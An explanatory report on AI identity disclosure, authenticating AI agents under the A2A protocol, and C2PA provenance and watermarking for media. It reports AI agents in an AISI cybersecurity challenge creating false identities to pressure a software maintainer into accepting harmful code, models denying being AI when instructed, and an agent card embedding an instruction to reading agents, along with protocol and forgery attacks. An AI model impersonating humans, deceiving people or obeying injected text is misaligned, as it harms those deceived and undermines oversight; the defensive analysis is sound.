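The EU AI Act and California's BOT Act require services to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and an honest company's phone agent can comply with a sentence at the start of the call. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model itself should also admit to being an AI whenever someone asks. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, put the question to six text models in many wordings. Most of the models admitted it almost every time under ordinary instructions, but under half the time when told to play a named person. When told never to admit it, all of them did so in fewer than 1.5% of cases. Adding an instruction to always disclose raised the rate, but it stayed below 25%. Asking is still useful because it takes only a few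 seconds and a "yes" settles the matter. A "no" is very weak evidence, since a fraudster can instruct the model to give that answer. The main benefit of the laws is that they leave lawful businesses no excuse for using a caller that hides what it is.

### Agents that invented people

Disclosure rules assume that somebody decides whether a machine will pose as a human. In July 2026 AISI found AI agents posing as humans without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by agents built on seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent created several false identities and used them to press the volunteer in charge of a public software project to accept harmful code.

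AISI ran the agents under unusual conditions, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task look impossible by the intended route. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The contact was in writing rather than on a call, but the case shows that an AI agent can adopt a false identity while pursuing an ordinary goal, without a fraudster directing it. The attempt failed because the person reviewing the code judged it harmful and refused it, regardless of who had sent it.

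## Authenticating an AI agent

A company dealing with another company's AI agent usually knows it is talking to a machine, but it also needs to know who owns the agent and whether the agent is authorized to do what it requests. Software can verify ownership fairly well, because agents can use the same signed connections as web browsers. Authority is much harder to verify, and none of the standard checks shows whether an outsider has taken control of the agent.

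The best-known standard for these contacts, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), lets agents from different companies find each other and hand over work. Google introduced it in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open software, took it over two months later. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026. A2A runs over the web, so it does not authenticate an AI that contacts a company only by phone. A voice agent would have to identify itself over the internet during the call, much as Android phones do in Google's check.

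### A purchase between two agents

Suppose an office manager asks her company's buying agent to order 40 chairs. Under A2A, the purchase goes like this:

1. The buying agent finds a seller's agent.
2. It downloads the seller's agent card, a file that lists the agent's name, skills, address and login methods.
3. If the card has a signature, the buying agent can check it.
4. It opens an encrypted connection to the address on the card.
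5. It logs in by one of the methods on the card.
6. It sends the order. The seller's agent either replies at once or opens a task, which has a number and a status that the buying agent can follow.

A2A has no standard directory for the first step, as Ghumare notes in *A2A v1.0* (2026), a developer guide. The seller's address may come from the manager, from a private list or from a website that publishes its card in the standard place. If the address leads to an impostor, every later check can succeed, because impostors can have their own card, key and encrypted connection. The grandmother had the same problem when she called back the number the caller had given her. The company should therefore get the seller's web address from a separate channel, such as a signed contract or an earlier order.

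### What a signature on the card adds

Before signing a card, the seller's software puts it into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces, so that copies with the same content match character for character. The buyer's software puts the card it receives into the same form before checking the signature. The check fails if even one character of the content has changed.

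AG2's *Card Signing*, the manual for a toolkit for building agents, explains that someone who can alter an agent's card can send the buyer to a different server, remove the login requirement or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks.

The card normally arrives over an encrypted connection from the seller's own website, which already prevents tampering on the way. A signature is more useful when the card comes from somewhere else, such as a directory that stores a copy. It also helps if an intruder has changed files on the seller's web server but has not obtained the signing key.

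There are three ways around the signature:

- **Use another key.** A signature can include the web address of the public key that checks it. An impostor can sign a false card with his own key and give his own address. A buyer's agent that fetches the key from there will find a perfect match.
- **Remove the signature.** Signing is optional, and according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) the specification advises clients to verify signatures when they are present. An agent that does only this will accept a false card with no signature at all.
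- **Reuse an old card.** The card format has no field for an expiry date. An old card with a valid signature could send buyers to an address that the seller has since given up and somebody else has taken over.

The buyer can prevent the first two by keeping a list of its partners' public keys and refusing unsigned cards from them. This works for regular suppliers but not for strangers.

### How the connection challenges the server

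A signed card is a provenance mark, so it isn't evidence of who is answering now. The encrypted connection provides that evidence. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, a guide to the protocol, requires an encrypted connection for all agents in production and advises the client to check the server's certificate.

These connections use TLS, the system that also protects ordinary websites. In the current version, TLS 1.3, the opening exchange, or handshake, works like this:

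1. The buying agent sends a new random number and its half of a Diffie–Hellman exchange, the method that ZRTP phones use to agree on a secret.
2. The seller's server sends its own random number, its half of the exchange and a certificate. In the certificate, an organisation that web software trusts confirms that a particular public key belongs to a particular web domain.
3. The server uses the matching private key to sign a digest of all the messages so far.
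4. The buying agent checks the certificate and the signature. Both sides work out the shared secret and use it to encrypt everything that follows.

The buying agent picks a new random number, or nonce, for each connection, so a signature recorded from an earlier connection fails. The handshake also resists a relay better than the spoken codes and safe words do. An impostor in the middle can pass the nonce to the real seller and return the real signature, but that signature also covers both halves of the Diffie–Hellman exchange. The signature won't match if the impostor substitutes their own half, and without doing so they can't read the messages they relay.

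An attacker can still put himself between the buyer and seller by using a separate connection with each. He registers a domain that resembles the seller's, obtains a valid certificate for it and waits for the buying agent to connect. He then places the same order with the real seller under his own name and passes the replies back, replacing the seller's bank details with his own. Both connections pass every check, although the buyer and seller are unknowingly dealing with each other through him. The certificate shows only that the server controls a domain name, so the buyer has to know the seller's real domain name.

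| | Signed card | TLS handshake |
|---|---|---|
| Type of check | Provenance mark | Live challenge |
| What it is evidence of | The holder of the signing key published exactly this text | The server answering now holds the key for this domain |
| Can an impostor reuse it? | Yes, but only unchanged | No |
| What remains unknown | Whether the text is true, and who is answering | Whether the domain belongs to the right company |

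If a buyer could have only one of the two, the handshake would be the better choice. It also costs nothing extra, since web software performs it automatically.

### How the buying agent logs in

An ordinary handshake identifies only the server. The seller also needs to know who is placing the order and has two main ways to find out.

In mutual TLS, the client also has a certificate and signs the handshake messages with its own private key, so each side answers a live challenge. But the evidence stays with the connection. As Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung explain in *AI Identity* (2026), a request often passes through several machines inside the receiving company, and those after the first cannot see who the original caller was.

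The other method is an access token, a string of characters that a login service issues and that the agent includes with each request. Most are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so a thief who copies one can use it until it expires. The documentation for certified, a package that adds mutual TLS to A2A, warns that a compromised go-between can relay requests with a stolen token.

A proof-of-possession token is tied to a private key. The agent must sign details of each request, such as the address, the time and a nonce, so a copied token is useless without the key.

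Before a seller can authenticate a buying agent, somebody has to register the agent with the seller's login service. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, points out that companies must register each agent separately with each partner. A firm with 10 agents and 20 partners would need 200 registrations. A draft internet standard would let an agent use a web address as its name and publish its public key there, so that a partner could look up the key without registering the agent first.

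Agents also have a reason not to identify themselves. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports that when a program openly declared itself to be an AI, it lost access to between a fifth and a quarter of the sites that served it under a browser's name. The sites were relying on an unverified name. Signed requests would let sites admit known agents and refuse others, so agents would lose less access by identifying themselves honestly.

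### What real agent cards contain

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026), the largest survey of agent cards so far, probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Two people read every card and classified 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. They had agreed on 300 cards before discussing the other 10.

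The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency tool. Its otherwise ordinary marketing text included a line, addressed to other agents, saying that "Einstein should be the top recommendation". This is much less serious than stealing money, but it shows how a card can affect an agent. The buying agent's language model reads the card's description while choosing a seller, so a sentence that a person would dismiss as advertising can act as an instruction.

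The low number of malicious cards is weak evidence that the system is safe. The readers judged only the text of each card, not what the agent did afterwards. Criminals also have little reason to attack a network this small. In a second count, API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found cards from 65 organisations and found that software following the standard could read only ten of them. That report is AI-generated, so it deserves less weight.

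Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of signed cards. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues did not report how many of their 310 cards were signed. AgentLair (2026), a vendor of agent services, wrote in May that almost no cards are signed. If that is right, a buyer who insisted on signatures would have very few sellers to choose from.

### Looking for lies in a card

A valid signature doesn't prove that a card's claims are true. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) compares the card to a business card, since anyone can print one that says "doctor". A dishonest seller can sign a false list of skills with its own genuine key.

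Guirao Aguilera and colleagues therefore built a detector that examines a card before an agent acts on it. It checks the format, looks for warning signs such as hidden characters, and asks a language model whether the text is meant to deceive. To test the language model's part, they took 60 benign cards from the survey and made ten altered copies of each, one per type of attack they had identified. The attacks included direct instructions to the reading agent, exaggerated performance figures and skills that didn't fit the agent's stated purpose.

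The best of the nine models tested, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the unaltered ones. Results varied greatly between models.

| Model | Altered cards caught | Their 60 originals flagged | Suspicious or malicious real cards caught (of 28) | Benign real cards flagged (of 282) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 1.7% | 89.3% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 5.0% | 96.4% | 25.9% |
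| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 15.0% | 100% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 0% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 33.7% | 5.0% | 96.4% | 14.9% |

On 260 wholly invented malicious cards, the models' catch rates ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%.

The 1.7% figure is one card out of 60, so the 5.0% on the full set of benign cards is a better guide to GPT-5.5's false alarms. GPT-5.5 raised 39 alarms on the real cards, and the human readers agreed with 25 of them. An attacker could do better than the test suggests by testing his card on the same commercial models and rewording it until it passes. Reading a card will not catch a seller whose description is modest and plausible but who keeps the customer's data.

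### An adversary that obeys every rule

In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked what a dishonest agent could do without breaking any of A2A's rules. They found 11 weaknesses, even assuming that everyone follows every requirement and recommendation in version 1.0 and switches on every optional safeguard, including card signing.

The researchers used language models to break the specification into 929 short statements, and built a map from them of 37 states an exchange can be in and 76 transitions between those states. Then they searched the map for harmful routes that no rule blocks. The search produced 17 candidates, and an automated check removed one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand and confirmed 11, rejected four because existing rules already prevented them, and found one duplicate. One run cost about $41 in model fees, so attackers can afford the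 same search.

The list also includes false skill claims, the lack of a clear rule about which signing keys to trust, and weaknesses that leave tasks waiting forever or let an agent see updates after it has lost access. One of the two weaknesses that the researchers consider most severe involves the number that identifies a conversation. A2A ties each task to the client that created it but doesn't do the same for conversations. A rival who has logged in properly and knows the number of the office manager's conversation can add a task to it, and the seller's agent may answer using what it learned from her, such as the most she is willing to pay. If the number is long and random, it is practically impossible to guess, so the attack depends on a leak.

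These faults are in the written rules, and the researchers did not attack any running service. A company can add its own protection, for example by checking who owns each conversation, but a buyer cannot see whether a particular seller has done so. The committee that maintains A2A has responded to the two most severe findings and is working with the researchers on changes.

### How the original requester disappears

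The other severe weakness arises when one agent passes work to another. Each agent in a chain knows only the one that contacted it directly. Suppose the seller's agent is dishonest and the chairs need delivering:

1. The manager logs in to the buying agent and asks for the chairs.
2. The buying agent sends the order to the seller's agent and logs in as itself. The manager's identity stops here.
3. The seller's agent asks a courier's agent to arrange delivery, and also logs in as itself.
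4. The courier's agent needs access to the booking system for the manager's building. It pauses its task and asks for authorization.
5. The request travels back through the seller's agent and the buying agent. A2A gives it no standard field for the agent that first asked, or for the person it is working for.
6. The manager sees a request that appears to come from her own buying agent. She obtains an access token from the booking system, which also learns nothing about the chain.
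7. The token travels down the chain to the courier. The seller's agent keeps a copy and uses it after the delivery.

Every login in this chain is genuine. The manager approves a real request without knowing who will use the result, much like the bank customers who read out a login code to a caller.

The specification has some protection against this. Ghumare explains that credentials should go straight to the agent that asked for them, over a channel that agent controls, because every agent in the chain can read whatever passes along it. The specification also forbids agents from assuming that a credential from one interruption covers later messages. Lotfi and colleagues reply that nobody can enforce direct delivery when the protocol doesn't identify the agent that asked. The advice is sound, but the manager can't reliably follow it in a long chain.

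### What a key cannot show

A hijacked agent can still pass authentication. If the buying agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page or an incoming message, it still holds its key, completes the handshake and presents a valid token, so these checks don't detect that its goals have changed. Otsuka and colleagues describe this as verifying the container and not the content.

A key also doesn't identify the model behind the agent. The operator can switch to a cheaper model, or change its instructions, and keep the same key. Because software is easy to copy, a thousand instances may share one identity. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys, where a valid login doesn't show which agent is calling.

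Companies can link a key more closely to a program inside their own systems. In Red Hat's design, a service checks which account a program is running under, then gives it a certificate, and the program signs its card with the matching key. A look-alike program under another account cannot serve a valid copy of the card. Red Hat acknowledges that an attacker who tampers with the card before the company installs the program would still succeed.

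Authenticating an agent does not establish what it is authorized to do. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, an A2A task request includes the message and the login credentials but no reference to the legal terms under which the requesting agent acts. A seller can therefore be sure that an order came from a company's agent without knowing whether the company has allowed the agent to spend that much.

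### Proposed repairs

*AgentDID*, a system by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), gives each agent a decentralised identifier, a name that its owner registers on a blockchain together with a public key. Trusted bodies issue signed credentials about the agent's owner, model, tools and test results. Unlike a personhood credential, which hides the holder's name, these are meant to reveal who is responsible. When two agents meet, one sends a nonce and the other signs it along with its credentials. The first agent can also set a small task with a deadline, such as summarising a new text, looking up the date and computing a digest of the text.

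The task is a performance challenge that shows the agent's tools work at that moment. It doesn't show that the agent is honest, since a dishonest agent can do the task properly and cheat afterwards. The check on the model is weaker still. The issuing body sends the agent a prompt and looks for a watermark in the reply, but an impostor could relay the prompt to somebody else's copy of the model. The operator could also switch models after receiving the credential. The system depends on honest issuers, although Xu and colleagues call it "trustless". In tests on a practice version of the Ethereum blockchain, the process took seconds and cost less than a dollar.

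A delegation token records who made the original request when one agent hands a task to another. In AGNTCY's example, an engineer approves the restart of one service, and the token names the engineer, the agent now acting and the agent that handed it the job. It also includes the task number, the one permitted action, an expiry time and a link to the acting agent's key. In the chair order, a token like this would give the booking system the whole chain of delegation, and the seller could not use a copy without the courier's key. The manager would know who is asking only if the request that reached her included the same chain, as Lotfi and colleagues recommend.

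AGNTCY does not issue these tokens yet, and Otsuka and colleagues found no standard for them that was ready for production. Each agent in a chain should receive only permissions that the previous agent has, but services from different companies have no common vocabulary for comparing permissions. AGNTCY also notes that software can check a named action but not a goal written in ordinary language. For example, a token can limit the courier to one booking, but software can't use it to check whether the buying agent chose good chairs.

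Registries would help with the first step, finding the right agent. AGNTCY runs a directory that several organisations can share, and Guerreiro (2026) has drafted a standard for registering agents that sign their web requests. A registry is only as reliable as its checks on who registers, and one that doesn't check carefully would repeat the mistake of Lingo Telecom, the phone carrier that accepted its customer's claims without verifying them.

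| Problem | AgentDID | Delegation token | Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right company's agent | Partly, through credentials about the owner | No | Yes, if it checks who registers |
| False claims about skills | Partly, through tests before issue | No | Only if it tests agents |
| Reuse of a stolen login | Yes, because each answer needs the key | Yes, if tied to a key | No |
| Lost original requester | No | Yes | No |
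| Which model is running | Only weakly, at the time of issue | No | No |
| Hijacked agent | No | Limits the damage | Can remove it afterwards |

Delegation tokens look the most valuable of the three because they would close a gap that no company can close alone, but they are also the furthest from use. Until they are available, a company can keep a fixed list of its partners' domains and keys, and require mutual TLS or tokens tied to a key. It can also issue a separate, short-lived credential for each job, with only the permissions that job needs. An outsider who hijacks the buying agent will still pass every identity check, but can do only what that credential allows.

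## Checking the signed record on a recording

A company or a camera can sign a video in much the same way that a company signs an agent card. The signature covers the file and a record of where it came from. This is useful when a recording has passed through strangers, such as a video of a public official forwarded by a neighbour. But the record usually names a camera or a program rather than a person, and a genuine old clip sent by an impostor passes every check. Researchers have also found serious faults in the main system.

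The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, maintains that system. It calls the signed record a manifest, or a Content Credential when addressing the public. Britain's government announced a trial on some of its own content in October 2026 (Government Communications, *Content Credentials*), so an official message is a realistic example.

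### How a video gets its record

Suppose a minister records a message about a flood relief fund with a camera app that supports the standard. In version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA (2026) describes a process that works like this:

1. The app calculates a hash of the video, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the video produces a completely different hash.
2. It writes a set of statements, called assertions. Two of them are compulsory: the hash, and a list of actions such as "created" or "edited". Others can give the camera model, the place or a thumbnail picture.
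3. It lists the statements in a short document, the claim, with a hash of each one.
4. It signs the claim with a private key and attaches a certificate, which links the matching public key to a named signer.
5. If it is online, it can send a hash of the signature to a time-stamp authority, a service that signs the hash together with the current time and returns the result.
6. It stores all of this inside the video file.

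If someone alters the picture, the video no longer matches its recorded hash. If they alter a statement, it no longer matches its hash in the claim, and if they alter the claim, the signature is no longer valid. A forger therefore has to sign the altered file again with another key.

When the press office trims the video in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a second manifest and lists the original as an ingredient. The file then carries its history, as long as every program along the way supports the standard, and many don't yet. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, for instance, covered only still images in December 2026.

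A certificate is of little use unless someone vouches for it. C2PA keeps a trust list of approved certificate authorities, which issue certificates to makers of cameras and software, and a separate list of time-stamp authorities. The blogger Sean Goedecke counted only 26 certificates on the main list. An older, interim list remains in use. According to Quinn (2025), C2PA planned to freeze it on January 1, 2026, while still accepting existing certificates.

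### What the receiver does

A woman gets the minister's video from a neighbour, with a link for claiming money. She can check it in a few minutes:

1. She gets the best copy she can, ideally the original file. A screen recording is useless for this.
2. She opens the file in a checker, such as the free Verify page of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard.
3. The checker looks for a manifest in the file, or at a web address that the file supplies.
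4. It checks the signature and the time-stamp, and whether the certificate leads back to the trust list. It may also check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, meaning cancelled it early.
5. It calculates the video's hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest.
6. She reads who signed the file, when, and what the history contains.

| Result | What she can conclude | What remains open |
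|---|---|---|
| Valid, signer on the trust list | This signer's key signed the file, and nobody has changed the protected parts since | Whether the content is true, recent or meant for her |
| Valid, unknown signer | Somebody with this key signed the file | Who that is |
| Broken | The file or record has changed, or the two don't belong together | Whether the change was harmless |
| No record | Almost nothing | Everything |

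The specification is unclear about the second result. Under one chapter, a record is valid even if its signer is not on a trust list, while another requires checkers to reject it. Checkers may therefore describe the same record differently. Either way, the receiver should give it no weight unless she already knows the key, because anyone can make a certificate in the name of a ministry and use it to sign a fake.

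A signed record that fails the check is a reason to look for a better copy, but it doesn't prove forgery. If a program that doesn't support the standard recompresses the video, the hash no longer matches even though the picture looks the same. The checker may also have looked up the manifest online and found the wrong one.

A missing record is stronger evidence of a fake when more of the supposed sender's genuine videos arrive with the record intact. Suppose the woman thinks the video is as likely to be real as fake, and that fakes never carry a valid record. If 2% of genuine videos from this sender reach people with the record intact, its absence raises the chance of a fake from 50% to 50.5%. If 95% did, the chance would rise to about 95%. No ministry is near 95% for forwarded videos, so she should treat a missing record as no evidence.

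Her best option is to look for the video on the ministry's own website, at an address she already knows. If it is there, with the same link, she hardly needs the signed record.

### Why the signer is rarely a person

In the first versions of the C2PA standard, a manifest could identify the people involved. Version 2.0, released in January 2024, removed the fields for identified humans and set up a trust list for certificates issued to hardware and software. The signer in the minister's case may therefore be the maker of the camera app, and thousands of other phones could produce a record that looks the same. An impostor who films himself with his own phone gets an equally valid record.

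An organisation can still sign its own videos. The specification allows checkers to accept additional trust lists and users to keep a private "address book" of signers they trust. A grandmother could in principle add her grandson's key, but they would first need to exchange it safely, as with the phone-to-phone checks, and would need software that makes this easy.

As with an agent card, a valid signature does not make the content true, even when the signer is known. C2PA (2025) acknowledges this. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that national cybersecurity agencies acknowledge the same about legitimate signers in joint guidance. The standard assertions also do not name an intended recipient.

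### An old clip passes every check

The easiest way to defeat a signed record is to leave it alone. Suppose the grandson sent a friend a video last year: "I've lost my wallet and I'm stuck. Can you lend me something until Friday?" His phone signed it. A criminal who has broken into the friend's account sends the file to the grandmother from a new number. Her checker gives these results:

- The video's hash matches, because nobody has edited it.
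- The signature and certificate are valid, because the grandson's phone really signed the file.
- The time-stamp is valid and gives last year's date.

This is a replay, and the grandmother's only warning is a date that she has to notice and understand. C2PA designed the record to last, so a time-stamped manifest stays valid indefinitely. That suits an archive but does not help someone who needs to know whether a request is new. She cannot send a nonce to a recording, so if the clip asks for money or any other action, she has to contact her grandson through a separate channel.

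A criminal can also trim the minister's video in a program on the trust list. The new record will be valid and may list the edit accurately, but someone who looks only for a badge will not notice that a sentence is missing.

### Lost and replaced records

Signed records usually fail because they are lost. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the evidence, explains that a manifest (the signed record) may not survive a screenshot or a conversion to another format. A hidden watermark that points to a stored copy of the manifest can reconnect it to the recording.

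A forger can remove the manifest, change the video, and sign it again with a different tool. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists this among the known attacks. Version 2.3 of the specification reduces the problem by distinguishing records signed at a low security level.

The receiver can also check where the file's history begins. Every manifest must state whether the signing program created the content or opened an existing file. A program that opened a file of unknown origin can accurately record that and sign the record with a certificate on the trust list. The signer vouches only for what happened after it received the file, so C2PA's explainer is too generous for a suspicious message when it says that such a file "can still be trusted based on the signer".

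### Nikon's camera signed pictures it had not taken

In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera through a software update. Within days a photographer, Adam Horshack, found that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken. He used the multiple-exposure mode, which can combine a new shot with an image already on the memory card. He left the lens cap on so that the new shot was black, and the result was the other image with a valid signature. It passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's checker, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025).

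Horshack then repeated the trick with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. The key worked as intended, but the camera's software used it to sign the wrong image, so he did not have to break any cryptography.

Nikon confirmed the fault on September 4 and suspended the service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) pointed out that this only stopped more owners from installing certificates. It did not affect pictures that cameras had already signed. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reported that Nikon then told customers it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Revocation was the right response, but it helps only if checkers look for it. heise online's *Photo news* found that some checking sites still accepted the false images.

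The problem extends beyond Nikon. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (August 2026), the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated image whose record identifies it as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. The app holds the highest security rating that C2PA's certification programme currently defines. A "captured with a camera" record is therefore fairly good evidence against casual fakery but weak evidence against skilled forgery.

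### What Golaszewski and colleagues found

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member works at the US National Security Agency. According to Goedecke, Krawetz seems to have led the criticism of the standard. The researchers examined version 2.2 of the specification, from May 2025, several checkers, and version 0.1 of the certification programme. They also analysed the core protocols formally with CPSA, a program that works out the ways a protocol can run when an attacker interferes.

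The researchers judged the system against five goals. C2PA claims to meet only the first two, but they argue that any such system also needs to meet the other three.

| Goal | Claimed by C2PA? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers detect changes to the record | Yes | Checkers accept keys that their owners know to be compromised |
| Checkers detect changes to the protected part of the file | Yes | The same |
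| Signer and checker agree on the time | No | An attacker can replace the time-stamp |
| Checkers agree with each other | No | One checker calls a picture valid and another calls it invalid |
| Checkers detect changes to any part of the file | No | An attacker can change the location data |

**Time-stamps.** The time-stamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed record refers back to the time-stamp, so someone can remove it and attach another. The researchers did this with an image, and the Verify page showed the altered date without a warning.

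This fault matters for the grandmother because the date was her only clue that a clip was old. An honest time-stamp authority certifies only the current time, so an attacker can easily make an old recording look new until the signer's certificate expires. A signer can also put a claimed time inside the signed record, where an attacker cannot alter it. But this is optional, and under the specification a checker objects to the claimed time only if it is later than the time-stamp or outside the certificate's dates, so an old clip with a new time-stamp would pass.

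**Revoked certificates.** Adobe's checker still showed Horshack's AI image as valid more than six months after Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Another checker, Verifieddit, marked the image invalid, but neither checker showed that the certificate had been revoked.

The specification makes the online revocation check optional to protect privacy, because asking about a certificate can reveal which file someone is viewing. It also forbids signers to use full lists of revoked certificates, on the grounds that they are large and slow to download. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that a full list is better for privacy, because a checker that downloads all of it does not reveal which entry it needs. Their argument is convincing, and checkers could reduce the burden by downloading the list once a day.

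Under another rule, a signature stays valid if a trusted time-stamp shows that it was made before the revocation, and this makes cases like Nikon's hard to fix. The rule is fair to honest photographers and works well when a thief steals a key on a known date. It works badly when a camera has been signing false pictures all along, unless the issuer backdates the revocation to when the false signing began.

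**Unprotected parts of the file.** The specification lets a signer leave some data out of the hash so that people can later remove private details such as a location. The Pixel 10 Pro left location data out of the hash. The researchers inserted a false location into one of its photos, and a certified checker displayed it without detecting the change.

A signed record without a time-stamp passes the check only until the signer's certificate expires. An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. A genuine official message can therefore show up as "broken" simply because it is old.

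C2PA's explainer describes a certification programme in which makers sign a legal agreement, supply evidence that they follow the rules, and appear on a public list. The programme also allows third-party testing. Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification relies largely on what makers report about themselves, with no examination of a product's source code or how it works. Both accounts can be true, because the programme can allow outside tests without requiring them. The word "conforming" on a checker therefore doesn't give a receiver a reason to trust its verdict.

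The criticism is narrower than it looks. C2PA never promised the last three goals, and it fails the first two because of how it handles compromised keys. According to UMBC's notice of a talk by Golaszewski, C2PA achieves its limited goal of making changes to a record detectable. Nobody has shown a way to alter a signed claim without the key. But an unreliable date and an unnoticed revocation matter as much as a broken signature to someone deciding whether to act on a message.

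C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3 of its rules, and Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.3 also lets a signing program state which version of the rules it followed, information whose absence the researchers had named as one cause of contradictory results. Golaszewski and colleagues report that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. They still want compulsory revocation checks, time-stamps that nobody can swap, protection for the whole file and independent audits of certified products. Until these are in place, they advise against relying on C2PA for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. The same caution applies to a request for money from a supposed relative.

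### Signing a live stream

The methods so far need a finished file, because nobody can calculate the hash of a whole video until it ends. Version 2.3 adds support for live video, which C2PA says is meant for broadcasting and streaming. Streaming services already cut video into segments, typically one to ten seconds long according to Irdeto, which sells video security. The sender signs each segment separately, and the specification offers two ways to do this.

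In the simpler method, every segment carries a complete manifest that identifies the previous segment's manifest. This links the segments in a chain, so a player can detect if someone has removed, inserted or reordered one.

The other method saves space:

1. The stream opens with a segment that contains one full manifest and a set of session keys, which are short-lived public keys for this stream.
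2. The sender signs each later segment with the matching private session key, which takes only a small addition to the segment.
3. The player checks the opening manifest once, then checks every segment against the session keys and its place in the sequence.

Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (2026) reports a trial in which session keys added 0.56% to the data, compared with about 5% in earlier work that put a manifest in every segment. The company sells streaming software, and the trial was a proof of concept.

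If the minister speaks live, a viewer whose player runs these checks can tell whether someone has spliced a fake passage into the broadcast. But the viewer sends no challenge, so an impostor could retransmit a complete old broadcast, including its opening segment. The signatures should still pass, and only the date would show that the broadcast was old.

### What a signed call would need

Nothing in C2PA's description of the live feature covers two-way calls, and several things would have to change before it could.

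The segments are too long to check before playing them on a live call. A player can check a segment only after receiving all of it, and waiting even one second would make conversation awkward. Signing every 20 milliseconds of speech would avoid the wait but would take 50 signatures a second. At 512 bits each, that is 25,600 bits per second, about as much as the compressed speech itself takes on many internet calls. It is better to play the sound at once and check it a second later. One signature a second adds only 512 bits per second, and an impostor gains little from one second of unchecked speech.

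Calls also lose data. Calling software skips a missing slice of sound instead of waiting for it, and the hash for that whole second would then no longer match. The sender could include a separate hash for each slice, but at 256 bits per hash, this would bring the added data back up to about 13,000 bits per second. Any service that compresses the sound again on the way would also break the signatures, as ordinary phone networks routinely do.

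A signed call would also need a nonce from the receiver's phone, as in CallShield, and the caller's phone would have to sign it together with the session keys.

The hardest part is confirming where the sound and picture came from. *Signing Right Away* (2025) explains that a signing program cannot verify that its input comes from the camera sensor, so an impostor could feed it a face swap through a virtual camera and get a valid signature. The paper proposes a protected hardware path from the sensor to the signing key. That would stop injected video if makers built it well, but an impostor could still play a cloned voice through a loudspeaker next to a genuine microphone. Sony's signing service tests for depth to catch photographs of screens, but only in still images.

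Finally, the grandmother's phone would need a way to check that the key belongs to her grandson and not just to a phone of the same model. But once two phones have exchanged keys safely, they can authenticate and encrypt the whole call without a C2PA manifest. Signed capture would add evidence that the sound came through a microphone. That would help against a fraudster who uses his own phone, but most families would gain more, and sooner, from a calling app that checks known keys.

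## Looking for a watermark

A signed record is stored alongside the picture or sound in a file, so a screenshot or converted copy may not include it. A watermark is part of the picture or sound and often survives in both. Software that generates speech or video can add a watermark to everything it produces, and a detector can later show that a suspicious voice message came from that software. But the impostor chooses the software, and many free tools add no watermark. Finding a watermark is therefore useful evidence, but the receiver can conclude almost nothing from not finding one.

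### How software adds a mark and finds it

AudioSeal, a system for marking AI-generated speech, uses two neural networks that learn together. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, describe how it works:

1. The generator reads the finished speech as a list of 16,000 numbers per second, called samples, and produces a second, very quiet sound of the same length.
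2. Software adds the two sounds together to make the marked speech.
3. The detector reads a recording and gives each sample a score from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that the sample carries the mark.
4. Software averages the scores and reports a watermark if the average is above 0.5.

Listeners don't notice the added sound because a loud sound hides a quieter one at the same moment in the same frequency range. Training teaches the networks to hide the added sound this way and to find it after edits such as filtering, noise and MP3 compression. The training software also deletes the added sound from random stretches, so that the detector learns where a marked passage starts and stops.

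Scoring a recording moment by moment helps when someone has inserted a fake sentence into genuine audio. When only one second of a ten-second clip was marked, the detector located that second almost exactly. Averaging the scores over the whole clip can hide such a passage. If three seconds of a ten-second message carry the mark, the average score is about 0.3, and a tool that gives only a yes or no will report no watermark. A useful checker has to show the scores over time.

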